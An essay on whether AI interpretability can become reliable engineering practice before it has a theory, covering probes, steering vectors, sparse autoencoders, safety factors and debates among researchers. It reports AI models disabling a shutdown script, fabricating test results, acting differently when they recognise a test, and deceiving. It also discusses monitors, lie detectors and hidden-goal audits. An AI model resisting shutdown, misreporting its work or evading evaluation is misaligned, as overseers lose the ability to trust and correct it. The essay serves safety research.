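# Can interpretability become a reliable engineering practice before it has a theory?

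## What interpretability does, and what a theory or a safety factor would add

Interpretability is the study of the internal workings of AI models, rather than their outputs alone. A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers set by an automatic training process. Developers design the training process but not the procedure that the finished network follows when it answers a question, and they mostly do not know what that procedure is. Interpretability researchers try to identify it by examining the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the internal causes of a model's behaviour.

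Companies now use interpretability when they audit frontier models, the most capable models available. An audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has dangerous or hidden tendencies, and it ends in a stated finding. Auditors usually give the model many tasks and read what it does. That works less well if the model can recognise a test and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives another reason to look inside models: the newest ones can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading the written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work. Over the past year, it has moved much of its effort to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months.

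Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives examples of evidence from inside a model. In one coding chat, an early version of the model could not run code, yet its reply included testing notes claiming that one of two game strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. An automated investigator passed activations from that passage through a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a network's internal numbers into English. The output described the notes as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In a second case, a simulated emotional-support conversation, the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned graders. Human reviewers examined the groups of such cases, and Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. In June 2026, Anthropic had already cited interpretability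 analyses as evidence that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

The coding transcript is enough to show that the test runs never took place. The readout adds a claim about the model's internal state at the time, that the false statement was not a slip. The transcript is little help in checking that claim, so it depends heavily on the tool that produced the readout. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn internal numbers into a description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true,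 or even readable, but the descriptions grew more informative as training went on, and the team checked its case studies with independent methods.

A record of past success is a decent reason to use the tool, but no accepted theory of these models lets an auditor work out in advance when it will fail. Some researchers regard this as normal for a young engineering field, since people made boilers, bridges and vaults safe by rules drawn from experience before science could explain them. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what the tools do.

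### How a language model computes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In a large model the list runs to thousands of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer makes two additions to them. The attention step carries information between positions, so that the list at the word "it" can pick up material from the noun that "it" stands for. The second step, a small network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as one sum:

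$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the set of lists that enters layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is that set after the attention step adds to it, and $h_\ell$ is the set that leaves the layer. The formula omits a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

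An activation is a number that the network computes internally while it processes an input, and researchers also use the word for the whole list of these numbers at one position. Because the layers only add to the running list, a researcher can split it into the contributions of the network's separate parts. Anyone who holds the model can inspect any of these numbers, change it and see what happens. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the situation to that of a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of an animal's body. Such a biologist might still be unable to say how the animal works.

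### Four tools, and what goes in and comes out

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations while the model reads texts with known labels, say "this is a test" and "this is not a test", and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. Take an activation of three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and suppose that fitting has produced the weights (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and a threshold of 0.6. The probe multiplies the numbers pairwise and adds the products:

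$$0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.5 \times (-1.0) + (-0.4) \times 0.5 = 1.6 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.9$$

The score of 0.9 is above 0.6, so the probe flags the text as a test. A second text with the activation (0.5, 1.0, 1.5) scores 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the probe does not flag it. If the researcher lowers the threshold to 0.2, the probe flags both texts, and the second flag is a false alarm if that text was an ordinary request. The error rate therefore depends on the collection of texts as well as on the probe's weights and threshold.

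A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If every "test" example in the training texts happened to be in formal English, the researcher may have built a detector of formal English instead. One of the unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is that probes pick up correlations in the activations, which need not be causes.

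A **steering vector** is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations, or subtracts from them, while the model is running, to try to change its behaviour. A common way to make one is to take the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding the probe's own weights to the second activation above gives (1.3, 1.5, 1.1) and raises the score from 0.3 to 1.35, so the probe will now flag the text. The higher score follows from the arithmetic alone. To learn whether the model also starts to behave as if in a test, a researcher has to run it with the altered numbers. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known success, a single direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, and warn that it may be only one of several internal structures behind refusal.

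Unlike probes and steering vectors, a **sparse autoencoder** doesn't need someone to think of a concept first. It is a second network that takes in a very large collection of unlabelled activations and learns a long list of features, which are patterns in the activations that are supposed to represent concepts. Given a new activation, it returns the few features that are present and the strength of each, and the weighted sum of those features is close to the original activation. A person or another language model then has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way. Some are useful for influencing a model's behaviour, but Barez and colleagues report evidence that many may be illusory or play no causal part. They also list duplicates, features that never activate, and features that change when training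 starts from a different random seed, so two inspections of the same model could produce different lists.

**Circuit analysis** takes a model and a behaviour and produces a wiring diagram of the components or features that matter for the behaviour and the connections between them. The behaviour may be one skill, exercised by a set of prompts, or the model's choice of one word in reply to one prompt. Researchers test a diagram by switching components off, or swapping in activations from another prompt, and checking that the output changes as the diagram implies. This is the most demanding of the four methods and comes closest to explaining the behaviour, but it scales badly. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviour that worries auditors unfolds over thousands of tokens. Even a correct diagram does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because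 other components can take over when a researcher disables one.

### Rules, fitted laws and theories

Steel wire rope illustrates the different kinds of knowledge that can lie behind a tool. A crane operator may follow a rule never to load a rope beyond a fifth of the breaking strength listed in the maker's table. This rule is empirical, meaning that past results justify it and the operator doesn't need to know why it works.

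A fitted law predicts more. Someone who breaks steel ropes of many diameters and finds that the breaking load grows roughly with the square of the diameter can predict the strength of an untested size. But the law doesn't explain why steel breaks, and it doesn't account for rust or for bending around a small pulley unless the sample included such ropes.

An explanatory theory describes causes. An engineer who knows how the separate wires in a rope share the load and how cracks grow in them can calculate what rust or a tight bend will do before any rope has failed that way. The engineer can also work out where the calculation stops being valid, which neither the rule nor the curve can show.

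Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction for AI models. A prediction without an explanation is like the word of an oracle, which one can believe only on outside evidence, chiefly the oracle's record of being right. With an explanation, one can examine the content. They want interpretability to produce causal explanations that an experiment could refute, and they require an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

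By that standard, interpretability today has many empirical rules, a fair number of fitted laws and only fragments of theory. A probe is a small fitted law, since it predicts a label from activations but doesn't explain why the two go together. An auditing pipeline that has produced useful findings on earlier models is an empirical rule. One fragment of theory comes from a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). Researchers worked out after training that the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which no person would use for the task. This is a full explanation, but it covers only one skill in one very small network.

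Researchers have not agreed that interpretability needs more than this. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, *or* to achieve other practical goals with it. Meeting the first half would require something close to a theory, while good workshop practice could satisfy the second. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a similar recent split between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory science and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. The paper predicts that a theory will come and treats interpretability's discoveries as well-defined phenomena for theorists to explain, much as findings in neighbouring fields once drove physics.

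### Two working assumptions

Most of the tools rely on two hypotheses about how networks store information. Barez and colleagues say the field's core hypotheses have not yet been rigorously proven.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If so, a weighted sum like the one in the probe example measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction strengthens it. In the strong version this is true of all concepts, and an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, each with its own strength $\alpha_i$:

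$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The weak version claims this only for some concepts, and there is good evidence for it. Simple probes work for many concepts in many models, and steering along single directions changes behaviour. There are also clear counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces and features that interact nonlinearly. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. An auditor therefore can't assume that it holds for a given concept. If the model stores a concept on a curve, a linear probe may work well on the range of texts used to fit it but become inaccurate outside that range, and the probe's score would not show this.

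Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores many more concepts than its activations have dimensions (each dimension is one slot in the list). Only as many directions as there are slots can be at right angles to one another, so the directions for any extra concepts must overlap with others. With two slots and three concepts, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart, and a concept present at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. In thousands of dimensions, a very large number of directions can fit with only slight overlap, which would let the network store the extra concepts with little interference. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the puzzle that led researchers to sparse autoencoders.

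The evidence for superposition is weaker than its popularity suggests. Neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even in a network with room for every feature, and sparse autoencoders can find sensible-looking features where there is no superposition, so their success is only weak evidence for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If they are right, there is less reason to use more elaborate tools. It is still unclear what the basic parts of a language model are.

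### What a factor of safety needs

Structural engineers have lived with ignorance for a long time, and their standard way of allowing for it is the factor of safety:

$$\text{factor of safety} = \frac{\text{load at which the thing fails}}{\text{load it is meant to carry}}$$

In *Factors of safety*, the engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025) describes a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000. Its safety factor, the breaking load divided by the working load, is about 5.2. Some writers call this a "factor of ignorance", and for most of history engineers chose its value from experience. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) notes that even now they may calculate stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

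The safety factor is only as good as the three things that go into it. One is a known load. If the crane sometimes jerks, and the pull on the rope briefly reaches 60,000 pounds, the true factor is 1.7. Another is a measured strength. A rope that has lost 40 percent of its strength to wear breaks at 62,040 pounds, which gives a factor of 3.1 under the steady load. Neither error is outlandish, but together they reduce the factor from 5.2 to just over 1.0.

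The third is a named failure mode, meaning a distinct way the thing can fail. A rope under a steady pull has basically one. A beam has several, since it can bend permanently, buckle sideways, buckle locally or break at its joints, and each mode has its own safety factor. Suppose these are 3.0, 1.2, 2.5 and 2.0. The beam's overall factor is then 1.2, the lowest of the four, so doubling its resistance to bending would not make it safer. A mode that nobody has thought of has no factor. Dr. Drang cites the Tacoma Narrows bridge, where engineers misunderstood the load, and the Liberty ships, where they misunderstood the brittleness of steel, and calls both failures of a whole profession.

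Even with all three in hand, the ratio is not a probability of failure. Take two designs with an average strength of 100 and an average load of 50, so that both have a factor of 2. In the first, strength and load each vary with a standard deviation of 5. In the second the standard deviation is 20. If both quantities follow independent bell curves, the distance to failure, counted in standard deviations of the difference, is

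$$\frac{100-50}{\sqrt{5^2+5^2}} \approx 7.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100-50}{\sqrt{20^2+20^2}} \approx 1.8$$

The first design fails less than once in a trillion times and the second about once in 26. Structural codes have allowed for this since the later twentieth century by splitting the safety factor into two parts, one for uncertainty about the load and one for the strength. American designers multiply a building's fixed weight by 1.2 and the changeable load on its floors by 1.6, because they know the fixed weight more exactly.

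Dividing a probe's score by its threshold doesn't give a safety factor like the rope's, because the score's zero point is an arbitrary result of how the probe was fitted. A score of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5. Adding 1 to every score and to the threshold changes the ratio to 1.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.2, yet the probe makes exactly the same decisions. The rope's ratio is meaningful because zero load is a physical fact, and the ratio stays the same when pounds are converted to kilograms. To calculate a real safety factor for a probe, an auditor would need a measure of how hard the conditions of use can get (for instance, how well a model might disguise a bad intention) and a test that raises the difficulty until the probe fails.

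A factor of safety and a theory also protect against different things. A factor of safety covers uncertainty about the size of loads and strengths in failure modes that engineers have already listed. It doesn't protect against unlisted modes, and a theory would be useful for finding those before they kill anyone.

### Five conditions for a reliable practice

This doesn't rule out reliability without a theory, but it suggests what an inspection method must have to count as reliable engineering practice, regardless of how much its users can explain.

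1. **A stated claim.** Somebody has to write down what the inspection is supposed to establish, in a form that could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this in numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment which is pervasive and still unknown is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment.

2. **A measured error rate.** This means the share of real problems that the method misses and the share of its alarms that are false, on cases where the answer is known. A count of readings is something else. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43 percent of audit transcripts scored high for internal test awareness that shaped a choice. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, that awareness changed behaviour.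 One would also want to know how often the 43 percent is itself a misreading.

3. **A margin.** The method should go on working when conditions are worse than expected, by an amount that somebody has measured.

4. **A domain of validity.** This is the range of models, inputs and circumstances over which the method has been shown to work. Training changes a network's weights, so a tool that passed its tests on one version may not suit the next. The readouts in Anthropic's two examples came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, while the finding they supported concerned the model that went on release.

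5. **A way of learning from failures.** When something goes wrong, the people who use the method must hear of it, find the cause and change the rule. The 2026 system card has a small instance. After incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

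## The case for building the practice first

None of those five conditions requires an account of why a method works, and several leading researchers are content to work without one for now. They would pick a safety problem, try whatever might solve it and keep the tools that pass a test, whether or not a theory follows later.

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made an early version of this argument in 2023, in a twelve-part series written from an engineer's point of view. Its second part, *EIS II*, begins with a real failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image service often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix it. Alice traces the neurons that seem to handle human and gorilla faces and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account, but when a colleague edits the model accordingly, it starts to label gorillas as people. Bob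 knows nothing about neural networks. He looks through the training images, notices how few show Black people, and mostly solves the problem by adding more of them and retraining the model. Casper concludes that engineers should judge interpretability by the same standard as every other way of finding and fixing faults.

Casper made up both researchers, so the story illustrates the view but isn't evidence for it. (One reader noted that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service labelling anything as a gorilla.) Another reader objected that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, and that it may have been wise to judge them gently. Casper's standard could likewise lead researchers to abandon a method that only needs more time. That is a fair concern when deciding which research to fund, but an auditor has to choose from the tools that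 exist now.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave the fullest statement of this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December 2025. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, turning their numbers back into a procedure that a person could follow. It now regards that goal as one of several bets, and thinks most additional researchers would do more good working on something else.

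Part of the case for building the practice first is disappointment with current methods. Sparse autoencoders leave some of every activation unexplained. When researchers build larger ones, they find new concepts in the part that the smaller ones left out, and they see no sign that the unexplained part will go away. Circuit analysis also has familiar problems with self-repair and long outputs. Agents are even harder to trace because they call other programs and react to the results.

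The other part of the reason is that researchers can experiment on problems they could once only imagine, because models now recognise tests, cheat on tasks and sometimes deceive.

The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have been with the legible structure, and it has made little progress on the tail. If this is right, an investigator can often find the main cause of a behaviour without understanding the rest. An auditor who wants to show that a model has *no* hidden goal has a harder task, because the goal might depend on the part that nobody has examined.

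The team answers the charge of giving up by saying that it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering but still aims to make advanced AI go well. Rohin Shah defended the approach in the discussion that followed, arguing that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work of this kind. *The Story So Far*, a later overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that researchers across the field have similarly abandoned the hope of one true technique, and that interpretability is "starting to feel exciting again".

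### What a proxy task is

The models that most worry the Google DeepMind team do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. The team therefore pairs each long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, with a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task might be to suppress that difference in a current model that already shows it. Before adopting a task, the researchers ask whether success on it would make them think they had come closer to the North Star.

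One project the team supervised addressed a common problem in which every training example contains a misleading cue that developers cannot remove. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The North Star was to control what a model learns despite such a cue. For the proxy task, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in every example, without changing the data. Several methods failed, but removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations worked.

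A proxy task can also test a prediction. If a single direction controls refusal, deleting that direction should make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and anyone with access to the model can check this.

The team came to want such tests through its own work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that he learned little in the first half of 2024, while the team was improving a score for how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations. Nobody knew what a better score would allow them to do. They learned much more once they used the autoencoders for tasks and compared them with simpler methods. Nanda argues that researchers can very easily fool themselves. An objective task guards against false results, and the link to a North Star guards against results that are true but useless.

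### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

The standard objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Google DeepMind raises this objection to its own approach, with the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. If 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, the detector scores 90 percent. The same detector would catch only 5 percent of the lies from a model that lies strategically and admits it in 5 cases out of 100, and its builders could not have predicted this from the benchmark score.

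The team responds by treating every proxy as fragile, and chose the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task is not the goal. It says researchers should regularly challenge their own task by asking how success on it could diverge from progress on the real goal, what they would miss by watching only this number, and what happens on different data. They should also use the North Star to re-examine the task, and adjust or drop it when it no longer tracks the goal. Where the best available task is very poor, the team would usually rather wait for better models to study.

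The team applies this scepticism to work it admires. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. The team considers this a good but far from perfect proxy for finding hidden goals in future systems. A small fraction of the training documents the searchers had were obviously suspicious, so some solutions came close to a clever text search. It is unclear whether those solutions would work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident.

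Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a further precaution, which the DeepMind team reports with approval. When Lindsey's team tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, they tuned the method on how well it suppressed that awareness, not on how much misbehaviour then appeared. The rate of misbehaviour could therefore still serve as evidence.

Amer (2026), in the sympathetic review *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, thinks that telling researchers to attack their own proxies leaves out the hard part. It doesn't specify when or how to do this, who should do it, or how they would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher, predicting that if a field scores understanding and results separately, its researchers will end up caring only about results.

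A reader of the DeepMind statement suggested how a proxy might fail in practice. Investigators can sometimes extract a model's secrets by writing the first words of its answer, for example "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. This works well on current models, but a later model might recognize the trick, so success today could be weak evidence that the method will work then. The reader proposed training a model to recognize the trick and testing the method again. This is a sensible way to find a method's limits, and it partly answers Amer's "how".

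The objection does not favour complete reverse-engineering, however. The reconstruction score that the team pursued in 2024 was also a proxy, and a worse one, because nobody could say what it stood for. Anyone working towards a distant goal has to measure progress against a nearer one. The remaining problem is that researchers can use a proxy task to test a stated claim only on the models they have, and they can only guess whether the result will hold for future models.

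### The simplest method first

Once researchers have chosen a task, Google DeepMind recommends that they try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, fitting a probe and adding a steering vector. The team admits to a bias towards fancy techniques, and says that added complexity brings more settings to choose and more places for bugs.

Its main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro resisting being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". The investigators read the model's reasoning and hypothesised that this apparent self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority, since the model could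 not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda compared this to a coding assistant that is ten minutes from finishing a job and presses "snooze" on a software update. He also described a harsher version of the test, in which the team told the model they would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one. The model let this happen when asked.

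So the investigators answered a question about the model's motives without looking at its activations. They changed one thing and saw the result their hypothesis predicted. But the explanation doesn't cover every case. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals. The method also works only where a model writes down its reasoning.

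Simple methods that act on a model's internals may be enough when simple external methods are not. The team's favourite example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting one steering vector for test awareness exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. The auditors had a very incomplete picture of how the model worked. The main lesson the team draws is that an intervention can be useful even when its users understand only the part of the system they are acting on.

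### One layer among several

Partial understanding is enough only if it doesn't have to guarantee safety. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expects that no method in current research, including interpretability, will evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems with high reliability, which he suggests might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to believe the well-known argument that interpretability could come close to a guarantee, because a deceptive model's internal workings should be much harder to fake than its answers.

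*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that the old argument holds outside testing to a strict standard without applying the same standard to interpretability. Interpretability tools also have errors, and superposition blurs their readings. It is also very hard to prove that deception is absent, because an investigator who finds no sign of it may have overlooked it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of a model would be enough, or even 99.99 percent. Nanda is somewhat cautious about this view because he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

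He still wants the tools. He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful," provided that other safeguards are used with it. Safety engineers call this layering of safeguards the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes in all of them line up.

How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose that a model commits 100 deceptive acts, that a monitor reading its written reasoning misses 20 of them, and that a probe misses 30. If the misses are independent, both tools miss 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 acts, so adding the probe cuts the failures from 20 to 6. If the probe misses every act that the monitor misses, 20 still get through and the probe adds only false alarms. A mediocre tool that fails on different cases can therefore be worth more than a good one that fails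 on the same cases. Nanda expects interpretability to supply such a "de-correlated signal", since it draws on evidence other than the model's outputs. This is plausible, but auditors would have to test it by running both tools on the same known cases and counting the joint misses, because separate error rates don't show how often both tools miss the same act.

### The argument from history

The DeepMind team argues from its own recent research, while others defend practice without theory by pointing to older machines. In 2017, the AI researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory, listing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio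 and the computer as examples. He thought this was because theorists, left to themselves, study simple things and take on a complicated one only after it has become important in practice. He said complaining about the missing theory was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot", the French engineer whose analysis of heat engines led to thermodynamics.

LeCun also saw a danger in insisting on theory. Researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees, even though the networks worked.

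The argument has spread since. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) adds the example of ships, which people built for millennia before the nineteenth-century equations of fluid motion, though it also warns that alchemists promised far more than they delivered. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* adds vaccines, which came before germ theory. *The Kutta Condition of AI*, a blog essay on early flight, uses the analogy to argue that companies deploying language models should keep the uses narrow, monitor them closely, put human oversight where failure would do the most harm, and learn from how the systems perform in use.

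As a case for relying on interpretability now, the argument has four premises.

| Premise | Can history check it? |
|---|---|
| Engines ran for over a century before thermodynamics, and other machines also preceded their theories | Yes, from dates |
| Engineers work by rules where the science is incomplete | Yes, from codes and design practice |
| Careful operation and accumulated experience produce safety | Yes, but only by separating experience from other causes, including later science |
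| AI models are similar enough for the same approach to work | No, this is a judgement about AI |

Steam engines did come before thermodynamics. A timeline in an online exchange between Taek and greysphere puts Newcomen's engine in 1712, Carnot's work in 1824 and the laws of thermodynamics between the 1840s and the 1860s. But engineers had some science in the meantime. Watt knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had measured the heat needed to boil water. In VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, the researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert objects to LeCun's comparison on the grounds that such engineers built on natural science. Some of the other examples are weaker. The main theorem about lift dates from around the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, although the full theory took decades longer. Radio did precede information theory, as LeCun says, but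 it came after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Machines seem often to precede a *complete* theory, but less often all the relevant science. The dates also show only that the machines worked, not that they were safe.

Engineers use rules where scientific knowledge ends, as the history of safety factors shows. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, extends the point to companies and software, which people already constrain through specifications, regulations and contracts without fully understanding how they work. How well such rules protected people is a separate question, best answered from the records of masonry, boilers and bridges.

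People who claim that experience produces safety usually cite aviation. LeCun told TIME, in *Yann LeCun*, that airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering, and that AI is the same sort of problem. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the process. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* reports that about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but that deaths per distance travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, which means they halved every seven and a half years.

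Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years. He adds that airlines could track a single outcome, a safe landing, whereas a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence. AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, since an auditor whom a model has deceived may never find out.

Learning from experience also requires surviving the mistakes. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as accepting that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but saying that it "will not wipe out humanity". The history of aviation is not evidence for that claim, because no air crash could have wiped out humanity. LeCun was confident because he thought language models were too weak to be a threat, but he was judging models far weaker than those of 2026.

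## The case for getting the theory first

Experience is a good guide as long as new cases resemble old ones. Researchers who want theory first think new AI systems may soon differ too much from earlier ones for experience to be reliable, and that today's audit tools would still give normal-looking readings if that happened. They disagree about the kind of theory needed, with some wanting to understand the mechanisms inside each finished model and others wanting mathematical laws for how training shapes a network.

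### Why a rule gives no warning

A pendulum shows the problem. Someone who times many pendulums, all with small swings, will find that the time for one swing grows with the square root of the length and doesn't seem to depend on how wide the swing is. A pendulum released at 10 degrees takes about 0.2 percent longer than this rule predicts, which is hard to notice with a stopwatch. But one released at 90 degrees takes 18 percent longer, and a long record of successful predictions for small swings would not reveal this.

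Physicists derive the same rule from Newton's laws. One step of the derivation replaces the sine of the release angle with the angle itself, and the two are nearly equal only when the angle is small. Anyone who knows the derivation therefore knows, before trying it, that wide swings will cause trouble, and can estimate how much:

$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

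Here $T$ is the time for a full swing, $L$ the length, $g$ the strength of gravity and $\theta$ the release angle in radians. The simple rule leaves out the last term. At 90 degrees that term is 0.15, which accounts for most of the 18 percent, and further terms make up the rest.

A tester with no theory could find the same limit by trying wider pendulum swings, which is roughly how the pragmatists propose to find the limits of a probe. But the tester would have to think of varying the width. Someone who spent a year changing only the weight and colour of the bob would collect more data without learning anything more about the limit.

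When auditors apply a probe fitted on last year's models to a new model that stores the concept differently, the probe will still return a number, and that number may look ordinary. They can vary the language, topic and length of the test prompts, but without a theory it is hard to know which changes matter. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* requires any future theory to be "solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot". Physicists teach the limits of each branch of physics along with the branch itself.

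Theory isn't complete protection, because it shows limits only for effects that somebody has included in it. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge had a theory of how bridges bend and still misjudged the wind. So the argument supports only the fairly modest claim that a theory lets people know in advance some of the limits they would otherwise mostly learn from failures. Learning from failures is harmless with pendulums, but when a model may be deceiving its auditor, the failure could pass unnoticed and nobody would learn from it.

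### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for understanding the models themselves in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He calls the current lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's view that inventions usually come before their theories.

Amodei likens training a model to growing a plant. Because nobody designs the model's mechanisms, developers struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Behavioural tests are least reliable for deception, because a deceptive model may deceive the tester. Amodei compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. He sees a similar weakness in defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. Developers can find jailbreaks only by trying prompts to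 see which ones work, so blocking a thousand doesn't show that none are left.

He wants a checkup for models, something like a brain scan, that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. His evidence that this is possible includes a traced circuit for answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In that circuit, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

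Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the model's concepts. Examining that share could reveal a problem, but it would be weak evidence that the model had none.

The scan also may not need a theory. Auditors could test whether it has a high probability of finding problems by running it on models with known faults. Amodei's argument does establish the need for evidence from inside the model, and the pragmatists accept this. They disagree with him mainly about how much of a model researchers must understand before the evidence is worth collecting.

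Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by the company's head, Eric Ho, gives reasons to expect progress, while conceding that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain. Researchers can record everything that happens in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like, and biologists have made great progress with far worse access. Networks also contain surprisingly tidy structures. For example, some language models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on interpretability full time, so the slow progress to date might be a poor guide to what a larger effort could do.

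Ho's example of the harm ignorance can do is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off". Ho thinks better tools might have let them diagnose the specific problem. That is plausible, although OpenAI could also have delayed the update based on their impression alone.

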